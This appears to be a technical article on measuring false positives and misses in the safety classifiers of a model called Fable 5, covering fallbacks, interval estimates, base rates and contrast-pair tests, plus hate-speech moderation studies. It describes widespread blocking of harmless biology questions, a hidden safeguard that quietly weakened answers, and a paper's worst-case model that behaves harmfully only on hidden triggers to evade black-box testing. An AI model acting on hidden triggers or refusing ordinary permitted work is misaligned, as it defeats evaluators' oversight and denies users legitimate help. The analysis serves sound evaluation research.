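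### Which model answered?

Okonkwo and colleagues also recorded the model name the API reported with each response. For all 1,945 refused items, that name was Fable 5. They concluded that refused questions were not falling back to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had said in its launch material that they would.

The most likely explanation is that nobody had switched on the fallback, which API customers must do themselves. Bricken and colleagues warn that it can't be enabled for a whole account, so programmers must include it in every request. Okonkwo and colleagues describe sending a single message with no system prompt and do not mention enabling a fallback. Anthropic's documentation suggests that a request without one would return a refusal naming Fable 5, which is what Okonkwo and colleagues saw.

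Their check would also have missed any successful fallback, because Opus 4.8 would have answered the question and the item would not have counted as a refusal. Opus would appear among the refused items only if it had refused as well. Successful fallbacks should appear among the answered questions, with the model name changed from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues treated the reported name as a useful signal, not as proof of what happened inside Anthropic's system.

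When a fallback to another model occurs, it is good evidence that a classifier caused the block. According to Anthropic, only a classifier triggers a fallback, so a server fault or the model's own refusal should not. The substitute model's name can also suggest which classifier acted. After an update, Anthropic listed Opus 5 as the substitute for Fable 5's biology requests and Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive cybersecurity.

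The absence of a fallback is harder to interpret, because the API returns the original refusal if the substitute model is overloaded or the tester has exceeded its rate limit. A tester who sends thousands of questions quickly may therefore see fewer fallbacks and more refusals at busy times, even though the classifier is behaving the same way. When the fallback fails for either reason, the response includes a recommended model for the retry, which testers can use to identify these cases.

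Once a conversation has switched models, its later turns may carry no marker of the switch. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the models that ran on each turn, instead of assuming the requested model answered.

Professional evaluators ran into these problems within days of Fable 5's launch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded switches between models in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

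Vals AI, a company that tests models, published results for two ways of scoring refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, since the first includes another model's answers and the second treats blocked questions as wrong answers.

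Okonkwo and colleagues also calculated accuracy on only the questions that Fable 5 answered. This raised its score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, from 79.7% to 96.6%. The higher score is a better guide to the model's knowledge, but it is not directly comparable with another model's score on the full set, because the classifier determined which questions remained.

Long tasks are harder still, because the model can change partway through. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The tasks that triggered the safeguards may also have been harder, so Opus may not account for the whole difference.

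Testers can make the record clearer by configuring their software properly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a task that ends in a refusal usually scores zero by default, as if the model had tried and failed. Testers can instead set Inspect to report an error whenever a model refuses, or to record every fallback.

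UK AISI also warns that the category of the original refusal is lost when a substitute model answers. Anthropic's later documentation shows the category in the switch marker, so testers may be able to recover it with a newer version of the interface. Otherwise, they can turn fallbacks off and accept refusals, which measures the classifier more cleanly but leaves more tasks unfinished.

### Context and accounts

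A tester who correctly identifies the classifier behind a block may still be wrong about which text triggered it. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, so suspicious text in a search result, an attached file or a stored memory can trigger a block even when the question is harmless. A user who sees only the question and the refusal would reasonably blame the question.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether a later one is blocked. Anthropic warns users who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that another may occur while the original request remains in the conversation. A tester who asks 20 questions in one chat could therefore record a block on one question, followed by several blocks that have little to do with the later questions.

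Fresh sessions avoid this problem, as long as the application doesn't add its own memories or files. The June tester used fresh sessions throughout. Okonkwo and colleagues sent bare API messages, so almost all of the text was their own.

On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the sender's account can also affect the verdict, but Anthropic does not explain what its account trust signals are or how heavily it weighs them. It also runs verification programmes that give approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations less restricted access. No refusal field in its API documentation shows whether the account affected the decision.

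A tester can check whether the account affects the results by sending the same harmless questions from several accounts on the same day. If the results differ consistently, the account is a plausible cause, but matching results rule out a difference only between the accounts tested. Testers who publish their results should at least state whether they had an ordinary account or had passed one of Anthropic's verification programmes.

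### Changes over time

Operators can replace a classifier without changing the name of the model it protects. Fable 5 had several changes in its first two months, and for almost three weeks of that time it was unavailable:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with very broad biology blocks and a hidden safeguard for frontier LLM development |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic announces that it will make the hidden safeguard visible |
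| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access for all users after the US government imposes export controls |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier, added in response to a reported bypass |
| 6 August | Anthropic updates the biology classifier in its own apps and on its own platform |

None of the evidence described above would have reliably revealed the hidden safeguard in the first days. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and promised that flagged API requests would return a reason for their refusal.

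The suspension also helps to date other people's tests. In June, ordinary users could use Fable 5 only from the 9th to the 12th, so the exam-question test must have measured the classifiers much as they were at launch. Okonkwo and colleagues published their study in July. Both results came before the August update, so they should not be used to describe the biology classifier that replaced the earlier one.

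A test report needs to name the platform as well as the model and the date. Anthropic updated the biology classifier first in its own apps and on the Claude Platform, with the versions of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, two people who sent the same question to Fable 5 on the same day could have been testing different classifiers.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the classifier has changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June triggered a switch to a less capable model. By the time of publication, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the system may respond differently to the same question from one attempt to the next. Okonkwo and colleagues sent each item only once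 under their main prompt, so their study can't show how common such variation is. Repeating every question several times before and after a suspected change would help testers distinguish the two explanations.

The August update was much larger. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should block, with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company said users would see far fewer fallbacks for questions about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework.

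This is probably a substantial improvement for ordinary users, given how many harmless questions the earlier classifier blocked. But a fall in fallbacks does not show what happened to false negatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier used to block 200 requests, 190 harmless and 10 forbidden. After an update it blocks 30, so fallbacks fall by 85%. If those 30 include all 10 forbidden requests, the update has removed 170 false positives without adding any false negatives. If they include only 5, the classifier now misses 5 forbidden requests that it used to catch.

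Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. An outsider could rerun the 120 exam questions from June to check whether false positives had fallen. To compare misses, they would have to send questions that the policy forbids to both the old classifier and the new one, which they can't do once Anthropic has replaced the old one everywhere.

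## Estimating error rates from limited queries

A tester who has labelled each question and traced each block to the classifier can turn the counts into error rates. They differ in what they divide by:

**false positive rate = allowed requests blocked / all allowed requests**

**false negative rate = forbidden requests let through / all forbidden requests**

**precision = forbidden requests blocked / all requests blocked**

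In the earlier invented table of eight requests, a threshold of 0.60 blocked two of the five allowed requests and missed one of the three forbidden ones, giving a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 33%. Two of the four blocks were correct, so the precision was 50%.

The 120 exam questions that a user sent to Fable 5 in June were all harmless, so they can only measure false positives. Any block on such a set is a mistake, so precision is zero however good the classifier is.

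### Intervals for the 120-question test

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 35.8%. Another 120 questions from the same subjects would probably give a slightly different count, and a confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance alone. Over many samples, a good method for 95% intervals produces intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time.

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate from n questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this method on 80,000 simulated test results with known true rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when the classifier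 blocks every question. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that Fable 5 is certain to block every such question.

One of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests is the Wilson interval:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The extra terms pull the estimate slightly towards 50% and keep the interval open when p is 0 or 1. For 43 blocks out of 120, the centre is 36.3% and the half-width 8.5 points, which gives a range of about 28% to 45%. The counts in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* give these intervals:

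| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Each of the other four subjects | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics together | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All questions | 43 of 120 | 36% | 28–45% |

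The tester described mathematics, philosophy and econometrics as "clean" after asking 45 questions without a block. That is probably close to the truth, since nothing in Anthropic's stated policy covers those subjects, but 45 questions are too few to rule out a block rate of several per cent. A classifier that blocked 5% of such questions, enough to matter to a company that sells mathematics tutoring, would still let all 45 through about one time in ten.

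The interval for all 120 questions is too narrow because it treats them as independent draws from one pool, when they came from eight subjects with block rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A standard correction for clustered questions, which Bowyer and colleagues also discuss, widens the interval to roughly 10% to 62%. They found that this correction is unreliable in small tests, and this test has only eight clusters. The tester also picked the subjects by hand, so no formula can estimate the overall block rate for "academic questions" in general. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating each subtask separately, which here means reading the table row by row.

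Even those rows account only for chance. The tester took the first 15 questions in each subject's file, and if the file groups similar questions together, the first 15 may not represent the rest. Sending each question ten times would produce 150 verdicts per subject and show how consistent the classifier is, but the test would still cover only the same 15 questions.

### Biology against virology

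The June write-up claimed that Fable 5 blocked 100% of high-school biology questions and 73% of virology questions. The difference comes from four virology questions that it did not block.

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising that is. Across both subjects the classifier blocked 26 questions and passed 4. If the subject made no difference, the chance that all 4 passes would fall among the 15 virology questions is

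**C(15, 4) / C(30, 4) = 1,365 / 27,405 ≈ 5.0%**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. All 4 passes falling in biology would be equally surprising and equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

Fisher's test is cautious with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible block rate as equally likely. For these counts, it gives a probability of about 98% that the true rate is higher for high-school biology. The size of the gap is still very uncertain, since its 95% interval starts at less than one percentage point.

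So the classifier probably did block high-school biology more often, but this is weak evidence for the tester's wider claim that the classifier "fires harder" on introductory teaching than on material close to research. High-school biology was the most heavily blocked of the three subjects that the tester placed near the biology boundary. The other two, college chemistry and college medicine, were both blocked less often than virology. Across all three subjects, the classifier blocked 32 of 45 queries, or 71%.

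More questions would have settled the narrower point with little extra effort. If each subject had 30 questions and the proportions stayed the same (30 blocks against 22), the p-value would fall to about 0.005.

Other contrasts in the test are already strong enough. The difference between eleven blocks in virology and none in computer security has a p-value of about 0.00005. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is even stronger because both models received the same questions. On 43 of them, only one model failed to answer, and it was always Fable 5. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that failed, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a trillion.

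### Sessions, queries and traffic

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the safeguards trigger "in less than 5% of sessions" on average. This is Anthropic's best-known figure for Fable 5, and it is a rate per session. The chance that Fable 5 will block a given question may be much smaller.

A session can contain many queries, and a single block is enough to count it. If each query has a chance q of triggering a block, independently of the others, a session of k queries contains at least one block with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Anthropic did not say how long its sessions were. Suppose they had 20 queries each and exactly 5% of them triggered:

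**1 − (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.26%**

That is about one query in 390. At the same rate per query, 40% of sessions with 200 queries would contain a block. Length may therefore partly explain why Fable 5 does so badly on benchmarks with long tasks. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives its fallback rate as 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, though the tasks' content could matter more than their length.

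Real blocks are not independent. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, who reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account, even when he had only typed a greeting. The published rate of 5% per session is compatible with any rate per query from 0.25%, if each triggering session contains exactly one block, to 5%, if triggering sessions are like his and every query in them triggers.

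Famulare's case also shows that an average can be a poor guide to one person's experience. An overall rate below 5% could mean that nearly everyone has occasional trouble, or that a small group of biologists can't use the model at all.

A much smaller estimate, 0.03% of traffic, is for a different safeguard, the hidden limits on frontier LLM development. It comes from the first version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June. Anthropic removed the estimate when it rewrote that passage to describe the visible safeguard that replaced the hidden limits.

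The 5% figure for the visible safeguards is an upper limit per session, based on early data, while the 0.03% figure for the hidden one was a forecast for "traffic", which Anthropic did not define. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show how much more often the visible safeguards triggered. The ratio is about 170 if the figures are taken as they stand, but about 9 if traffic means individual requests and sessions consist of 20 independent requests.

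The figures also don't overlap. The hidden safeguard never caused a fallback, so any session it altered would have counted among the 95% that Anthropic said had no fallback. Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" in those sessions as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but this can't have been true of the few sessions that the hidden safeguard altered.

Anthropic expected the 0.03% of affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations together sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. That share would have been smaller if they were larger organisations that sent more traffic, but an AI laboratory's rate could easily have been a thousand times the average.

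Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% across 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra conversations. Treating those 19 as a simple count gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. The 0.38% is comparable with a later figure only if both count the same unit, since a classifier can look much better when the denominator changes from conversations to single messages.

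Anthropic does not state the denominator for two of its more recent claims. In August, it reported the fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks without giving the rate before or after. As of September 2026, a help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. If the company divides by all harmless traffic, biology could rank well because few people ask about it. If it divides by harmless biology questions, the classifier has improved a lot since it blocked 15 out of 15 in June. Rerunning the June questions would help settle this, though virology needs separate treatment because Anthropic still counts it as dual-use and blocks it on purpose.

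### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an excellent classifier will block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Take an invented classifier that detects 99% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of allowed ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is forbidden. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Number of requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100 | 99 |
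| Allowed | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |

The precision is 99 / 50,099, or about 0.2%, which means there are roughly 500 wrongful blocks for every correct one. Nearly every user who complained about a block would be right, even though the classifier stops 99 of every 100 forbidden requests.

The general formula, where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate (the share of all requests that are forbidden), is

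**precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))**

When b is this small, precision depends almost entirely on f. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.001%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference.

The same invented classifier would have a precision of 99.5% in a test where half the prompts are forbidden. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in service, which an outsider can't work out because only the operator sees the traffic. Even the operator has to estimate the base rate, since it doesn't know how many of the requests that got through were forbidden.

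Complaints are a poor measure of a classifier because their number grows with the number of users, even if the false positive rate stays the same. The Register noted that, with an estimated 18 to 30 million users, even a small percentage of blocked users "makes a racket". Complaints also leave out false negatives, since people who got forbidden help have no reason to complain.

### Why misses are harder to measure

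Suppose a tester sends n forbidden prompts and the classifier blocks every one. If its true miss rate were r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5% when r is 1%:

**0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299**

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts without a miss, or 473 with one miss. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a miss. In general, after n prompts without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. These numbers allow for error in one direction only. The two-sided Wilson interval would require 381 prompts without a miss for the 1% claim.

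The arithmetic is the same for false positives, but the test questions are easier to get. A tester can take 299 harmless questions from a public benchmark in a few minutes, while 299 forbidden ones require an expert to write them and a policy precise enough to confirm that each is forbidden. Sending forbidden questions may also break the operator's terms, and publishing any that the classifier misses is dangerous.

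The prompts also have to be independent. Thirty requests, each reworded ten times, make 300 prompts, but a classifier that recognises one wording will often recognise the others. If the verdicts on rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the classifier missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent prompts.

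Reports of zero misses often leave out the number of attempts. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an outside partner had tested Fable 5 with harmful single-turn cyber requests, both plain and combined with 30 public bypass techniques, and that the model complied with none. The announcement does not give the number of requests. Zero misses in 30 requests is consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, and zero in 3,000 with up to 0.1%.

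Some studies count discoveries instead. Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's classifiers by the number of serious vulnerabilities that hired attackers found per thousand queries. This rate allows a fair comparison between campaigns of different sizes, but it isn't a false negative rate, because many of the queries in the denominator may have been harmless or exploratory. They also count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That presumably removes people who weren't seriously attacking the system, but it would also remove anyone skilled enough to be refused less often than that.

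The main difficulty is that attackers don't sample at random. Even if they made independent attempts, a miss rate of 0.5% would give them a 92% chance of at least one success in 500 tries. Real attackers learn from each refusal and focus on what seems to work, so their success rate can be far higher than the average over a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic's external bug bounty found no universal bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The 1,000 hours can't be converted into a confidence interval, because hours of effort aren't interchangeable in the way that random samples are.

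### Srivastava's limit on black-box tests

A random sample can miss a rare weakness. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large an error this can cause in the worst case. The paper is about AI models in general, but its reasoning also applies to a model protected by a classifier.

It compares two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it does something harmful. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. L is the average extra harm per trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws m inputs independently from the test distribution, sees only the outputs, and tries to estimate the average harm in real use.

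With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m inputs is a trigger. The two models then produce the same outputs, and the tester can't tell which one is being tested. But their average harm in real use differs by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to the truth for both. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, for at least one of the two models

**expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m**

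Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 10% of real inputs, and L is 1. A tester who sends 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. The true average harm is either 0 or 10 percentage points, and the bound gives an expected error of at least 2.3 points. The real error would be larger, because a tester who saw no trigger and guessed 5 points would be off by 5 points in either case.

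The result depends on strong assumptions. The unsafe model must give no sign of being different except on triggers, where the difference must be unmistakable (although Srivastava also covers partial signs). The tester must have no samples from real use and choose inputs at random.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each question based on earlier answers, as good testers do. The paper counters this strategy by scattering the triggers so that every possible question has the same chance ε of being one. The minimum error is then (εL / 4)(1 − mε), or only about 0.002 percentage points with the same invented numbers. It is this small because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in the test. To make triggers common in real use but impossible for a clever tester to find, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the real setting holds a cryptographic secret that generates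 them.

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The bounds are not evidence that Fable 5 or its classifiers contain hidden triggers. A tester who suspected the hidden safeguard on frontier LLM development would also have done better to ask about that topic than to sample ordinary traffic, where the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests. The tester would still have had to recognise a weakened answer.

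The bound mostly does not apply to an ordinary false positive test. Someone who wants to know how often a classifier blocks high-school biology questions can sample those questions, so the test inputs match the inputs that the estimate is about. The tester can also see the blocks, which were common in June. A Wilson interval on a random sample describes the remaining uncertainty well enough.

The bound matters when someone applies a rate from one set of questions to another. In June, Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 mathematics questions but all 15 on high-school biology, so a tester who sent only the mathematics questions would have badly underestimated how often it blocks biology students' questions. The mismatch is more dangerous for misses, because an attacker who finds a bypass will use it every time. If one forbidden prompt in a million works as a bypass, a tester sampling at random would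 need a million prompts, on average, to find one.

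## Finding which content moves the decision

In June, Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and none of the 15 mathematics questions. Subject is the most obvious difference between the two sets, but they may also differ in vocabulary, length and how often they mention living things. To find out which difference affects blocking, a tester needs questions that vary these features independently. These questions can all be harmless.

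### Categories, pairs and graded series

The easiest method is to sort questions into categories and compare the block rates. Okonkwo and colleagues did this with eight biomedical benchmarks. Fable 5 refused nothing in two sets of radiology questions. On the others, its refusal rates ranged from 8.0% on specialist exam questions with clinical images to 99.4% on RareBench, a set of rare-disease cases. It refused 20.0% of PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and 41.5% of PathVQA, which asks about images of diseased tissue.

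Basic-science questions made up 62.5% of the 32 refusals in the exam set with images, but only 13.6% of the 368 answered questions. Fable 5 therefore refused 20 of 70 basic-science questions (29%) and 12 of the other 330 (4%). On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it refused 205 of 679 questions (30%) from the basic-science part of the exam and 17 of 594 (3%) from the rest. The two sets use different labels, so this agreement is good evidence that basic science raises the refusal rate. It doesn't show which feature of a basic-science question is responsible.

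A contrast pair is two versions of a question that differ in one feature. A tester who suspects that microbe names cause blocks could ask why yeast stops growing in a cold kitchen, then ask the same about basil. One pair proves little because yeast and basil differ in many other ways, so the tester needs many pairs with different words and sentences.

Only the pairs with two different verdicts show an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester sends 50 pairs and gets matching verdicts on 40. In 9 of the other 10 the classifier blocks only the microbe question, and in 1 it blocks only the plant question. The microbe word has raised the block rate by (9 − 1)/50, or 16 percentage points. If the word made no difference, each of those 10 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would be

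**2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.1%**

Some features come in degrees. A tester could ask biologists to rate harmless questions from 0 (kitchen science) to 10 (a graduate textbook) by how technical they are, and send several from each level. A logistic curve can summarise the results:

**P(block) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))**

Here x is the level of the question, and x₀ is the level at which the classifier blocks half of the questions. The steepness k measures how quickly the block rate rises around that point. This table uses an invented x₀ of 6:

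| Level x | Blocked if k = 1.5 | Blocked if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 77% |

With k at 1.5, the block rate climbs from 10% to 90% over about three levels, so the rating predicts the verdict well. With k at 0.3, the same climb would take about 15 levels, more than the scale has. If an update to the classifier moved x₀ from 6 to 8 and left k at 1.5, the block rate for questions at level 6 would fall from 50% to 5%.

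A low k can mean either that the classifier gives different verdicts when it receives the same question twice, or that it responds to something the biologists didn't rate. The tester can tell these apart by repeating each question. If each question keeps getting the same verdict but questions at the same level get different verdicts, the scale is measuring the wrong feature.

The block rate must also keep rising along the scale for the curve to fit. The three bands in the June exam test ran from plainly benign subjects to those where the tester expected blocks, but the block rates were 0%, 71% and 37%. The last band combined virology with computer security, which Anthropic treats as separate policy areas, so the bands did not form a single scale.

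### Group names in hate-speech moderation

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods to test five commercial services that online platforms use to screen posts. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective, which comes from Google's sister company Jigsaw. All five return scores, which make small effects much easier to detect than hard labels would.

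The texts came from four public datasets that label each text as hateful or harmless. The pattern is clear in two of them, ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or irony instead of slurs, while HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts blocked | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts blocked | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
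|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Every service missed more hate when it was implicit and blocked more harmless text when the language was explicit. The 33.2% for OpenAI is probably a misprint. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy the paper reports for OpenAI implies a miss rate of about 54%.

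Some of these mistakes come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, yet a randomly chosen hateful text had an 82.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate.

Error rates also differed by the group a text was about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only 200 of them were hateful. But texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another, so Hartmann and colleagues also made contrast pairs of sentences. They used 34 pairs of neutral words to replace the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant group, then compared the scores. This produced 25,738 contrast pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

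The names of most marginalised groups raised the score, though only slightly for some. Words for LGBTQIA+ people had the strongest effect overall, and it appeared in every service. Words for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the names of Latino groups often lowered it. The effects were larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score near the maximum. A rise of 0.24 changes the verdict only if the sentence was fairly close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that had scored 0.30 would now be blocked, but one that had scored 0.05 would not.

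Google's service had blocked so much harmless text about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected its scores to rise sharply when they swapped in the group's name. The scores did not rise sharply, and the researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the blocking, rather than the name itself.

To see which words contributed most, they used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words of a text. SHAP hides different combinations of words and averages how much the score rises when each word reappears. Suppose that only two words in a text matter, and that the score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.2 with only the second visible and 0.9 with both. Their contributions are

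**first word: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)] = 0.55**

**second word: ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.25**

These add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A text of n words has 2ⁿ combinations, so SHAP normally works from a sample of them. Hartmann and colleagues still needed more than a million queries, even though they analysed only the misclassified texts in two of the datasets.

When the services blocked harmless text, words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were often among the largest contributors to the score. When they missed hateful text, cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" had often lowered the score. Two of the researchers then read 928 of the wrongly blocked texts and 1,086 of the missed ones. Counter-speech, which challenges hate and often uses the same vocabulary, accounted for 6% to 9% of the wrongful blocks, depending on the service. Slurs that a group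 had reclaimed accounted for up to 10%, and neutral sentences that named a group accounted for up to 27%. Among the missed texts, 19% to 28% were implicit hate.

This is convincing evidence that the services relied too heavily on the names of groups, because the word swaps and the SHAP results support each other and have different weaknesses. SHAP leaves gaps in sentences, so the classifier scores text no user would write. The researchers also applied SHAP only to mistakes, so it can't show whether group names matter more in wrongful blocks than in correct ones. The word swaps kept the sentences whole and covered both hateful and harmless texts. The percentages from the reading are less certain, because in 11% to 30% of cases, depending on the service and the type of mistake, the readers disagreed with the dataset's label, could not decide on one, or could not explain the error.

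The services may have learned this pattern from their training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the marginalised groups' names used in the swaps were labelled "hate", and a classifier trained on similar text could learn to treat the names themselves as a sign of hate. *Lost in Moderation* can't confirm this because most of the companies disclose little about how they trained their systems.

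*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) uses a factorial design to keep such correlations out of the test set. The design combines every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the other parts, so each group appears in the same contexts. The test set contains more than 1.3 million sentences covering 125 groups, and seven systems scored them. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences, so a tester can't assume that an explanation for one classifier holds for another.

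Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, measured fairness and consistency in four closed commercial services. One measure, demographic parity, requires a classifier to flag the same share of texts from every group. Another, conditional statistical parity, compares only texts that are alike in other relevant respects. They found gaps between groups, and the size of the gaps depended partly on the threshold. They also found that small, natural rewrites changed some verdicts. But when they checked the rewrites by hand, they found that some had changed the meaning of the text, so a different verdict on those may have been correct. Contrast pairs carry the same risk, so someone has to read both versions before counting a changed verdict as a mistake.

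### Five explanations for 1,115 refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations for why Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench.

| Explanation | What the researchers compared | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms that mention early death | Refused 621 of 621 cases with such a term and 494 of 501 without | Ruled out |
| The clinical role in the prompt | 23 of 25 refused cases refused again after rewording | Mostly ruled out |
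| Length of the symptom list | Average of 15.0 symptoms in the 2 cases that changed and 12.6 in the 23 that didn't | Ruled out |
| Biological mechanisms in the symptom list | Refusal rates of 100.0% and 99.4% | Ruled out |
| Type of disease | Refusal rates from 48.8% to 99.7% across RareBench's four sources | Strongest signal |

Several of these verdicts are too confident. Fable 5 refused all but seven cases, which leaves little to test any explanation against, and the refusal rates of two groups can hardly differ when both are close to 100%. The comparison of list lengths rests on two cases. None of the seven cases that Fable 5 did not refuse included a term for early death, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 290 if the term made no difference. Early death may still not be the cause, because these terms are common in severe childhood diseases, and the type of disease could explain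 both the term and the refusal. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare cases with and without the term within one type of disease.

The evidence for disease type has a more serious problem. Okonkwo and colleagues say the four rates in that comparison come from the original prompt, but their case counts don't fit that claim. They list 624, 40, 369 and 82 cases for the four sources, a total of 1,115. *RareBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists 624, 40, 370 and 88, a total of 1,122. Okonkwo and colleagues must therefore have calculated the rates only on cases that Fable 5 had already refused, for which the refusal rate under the original prompt is 100% by definition.

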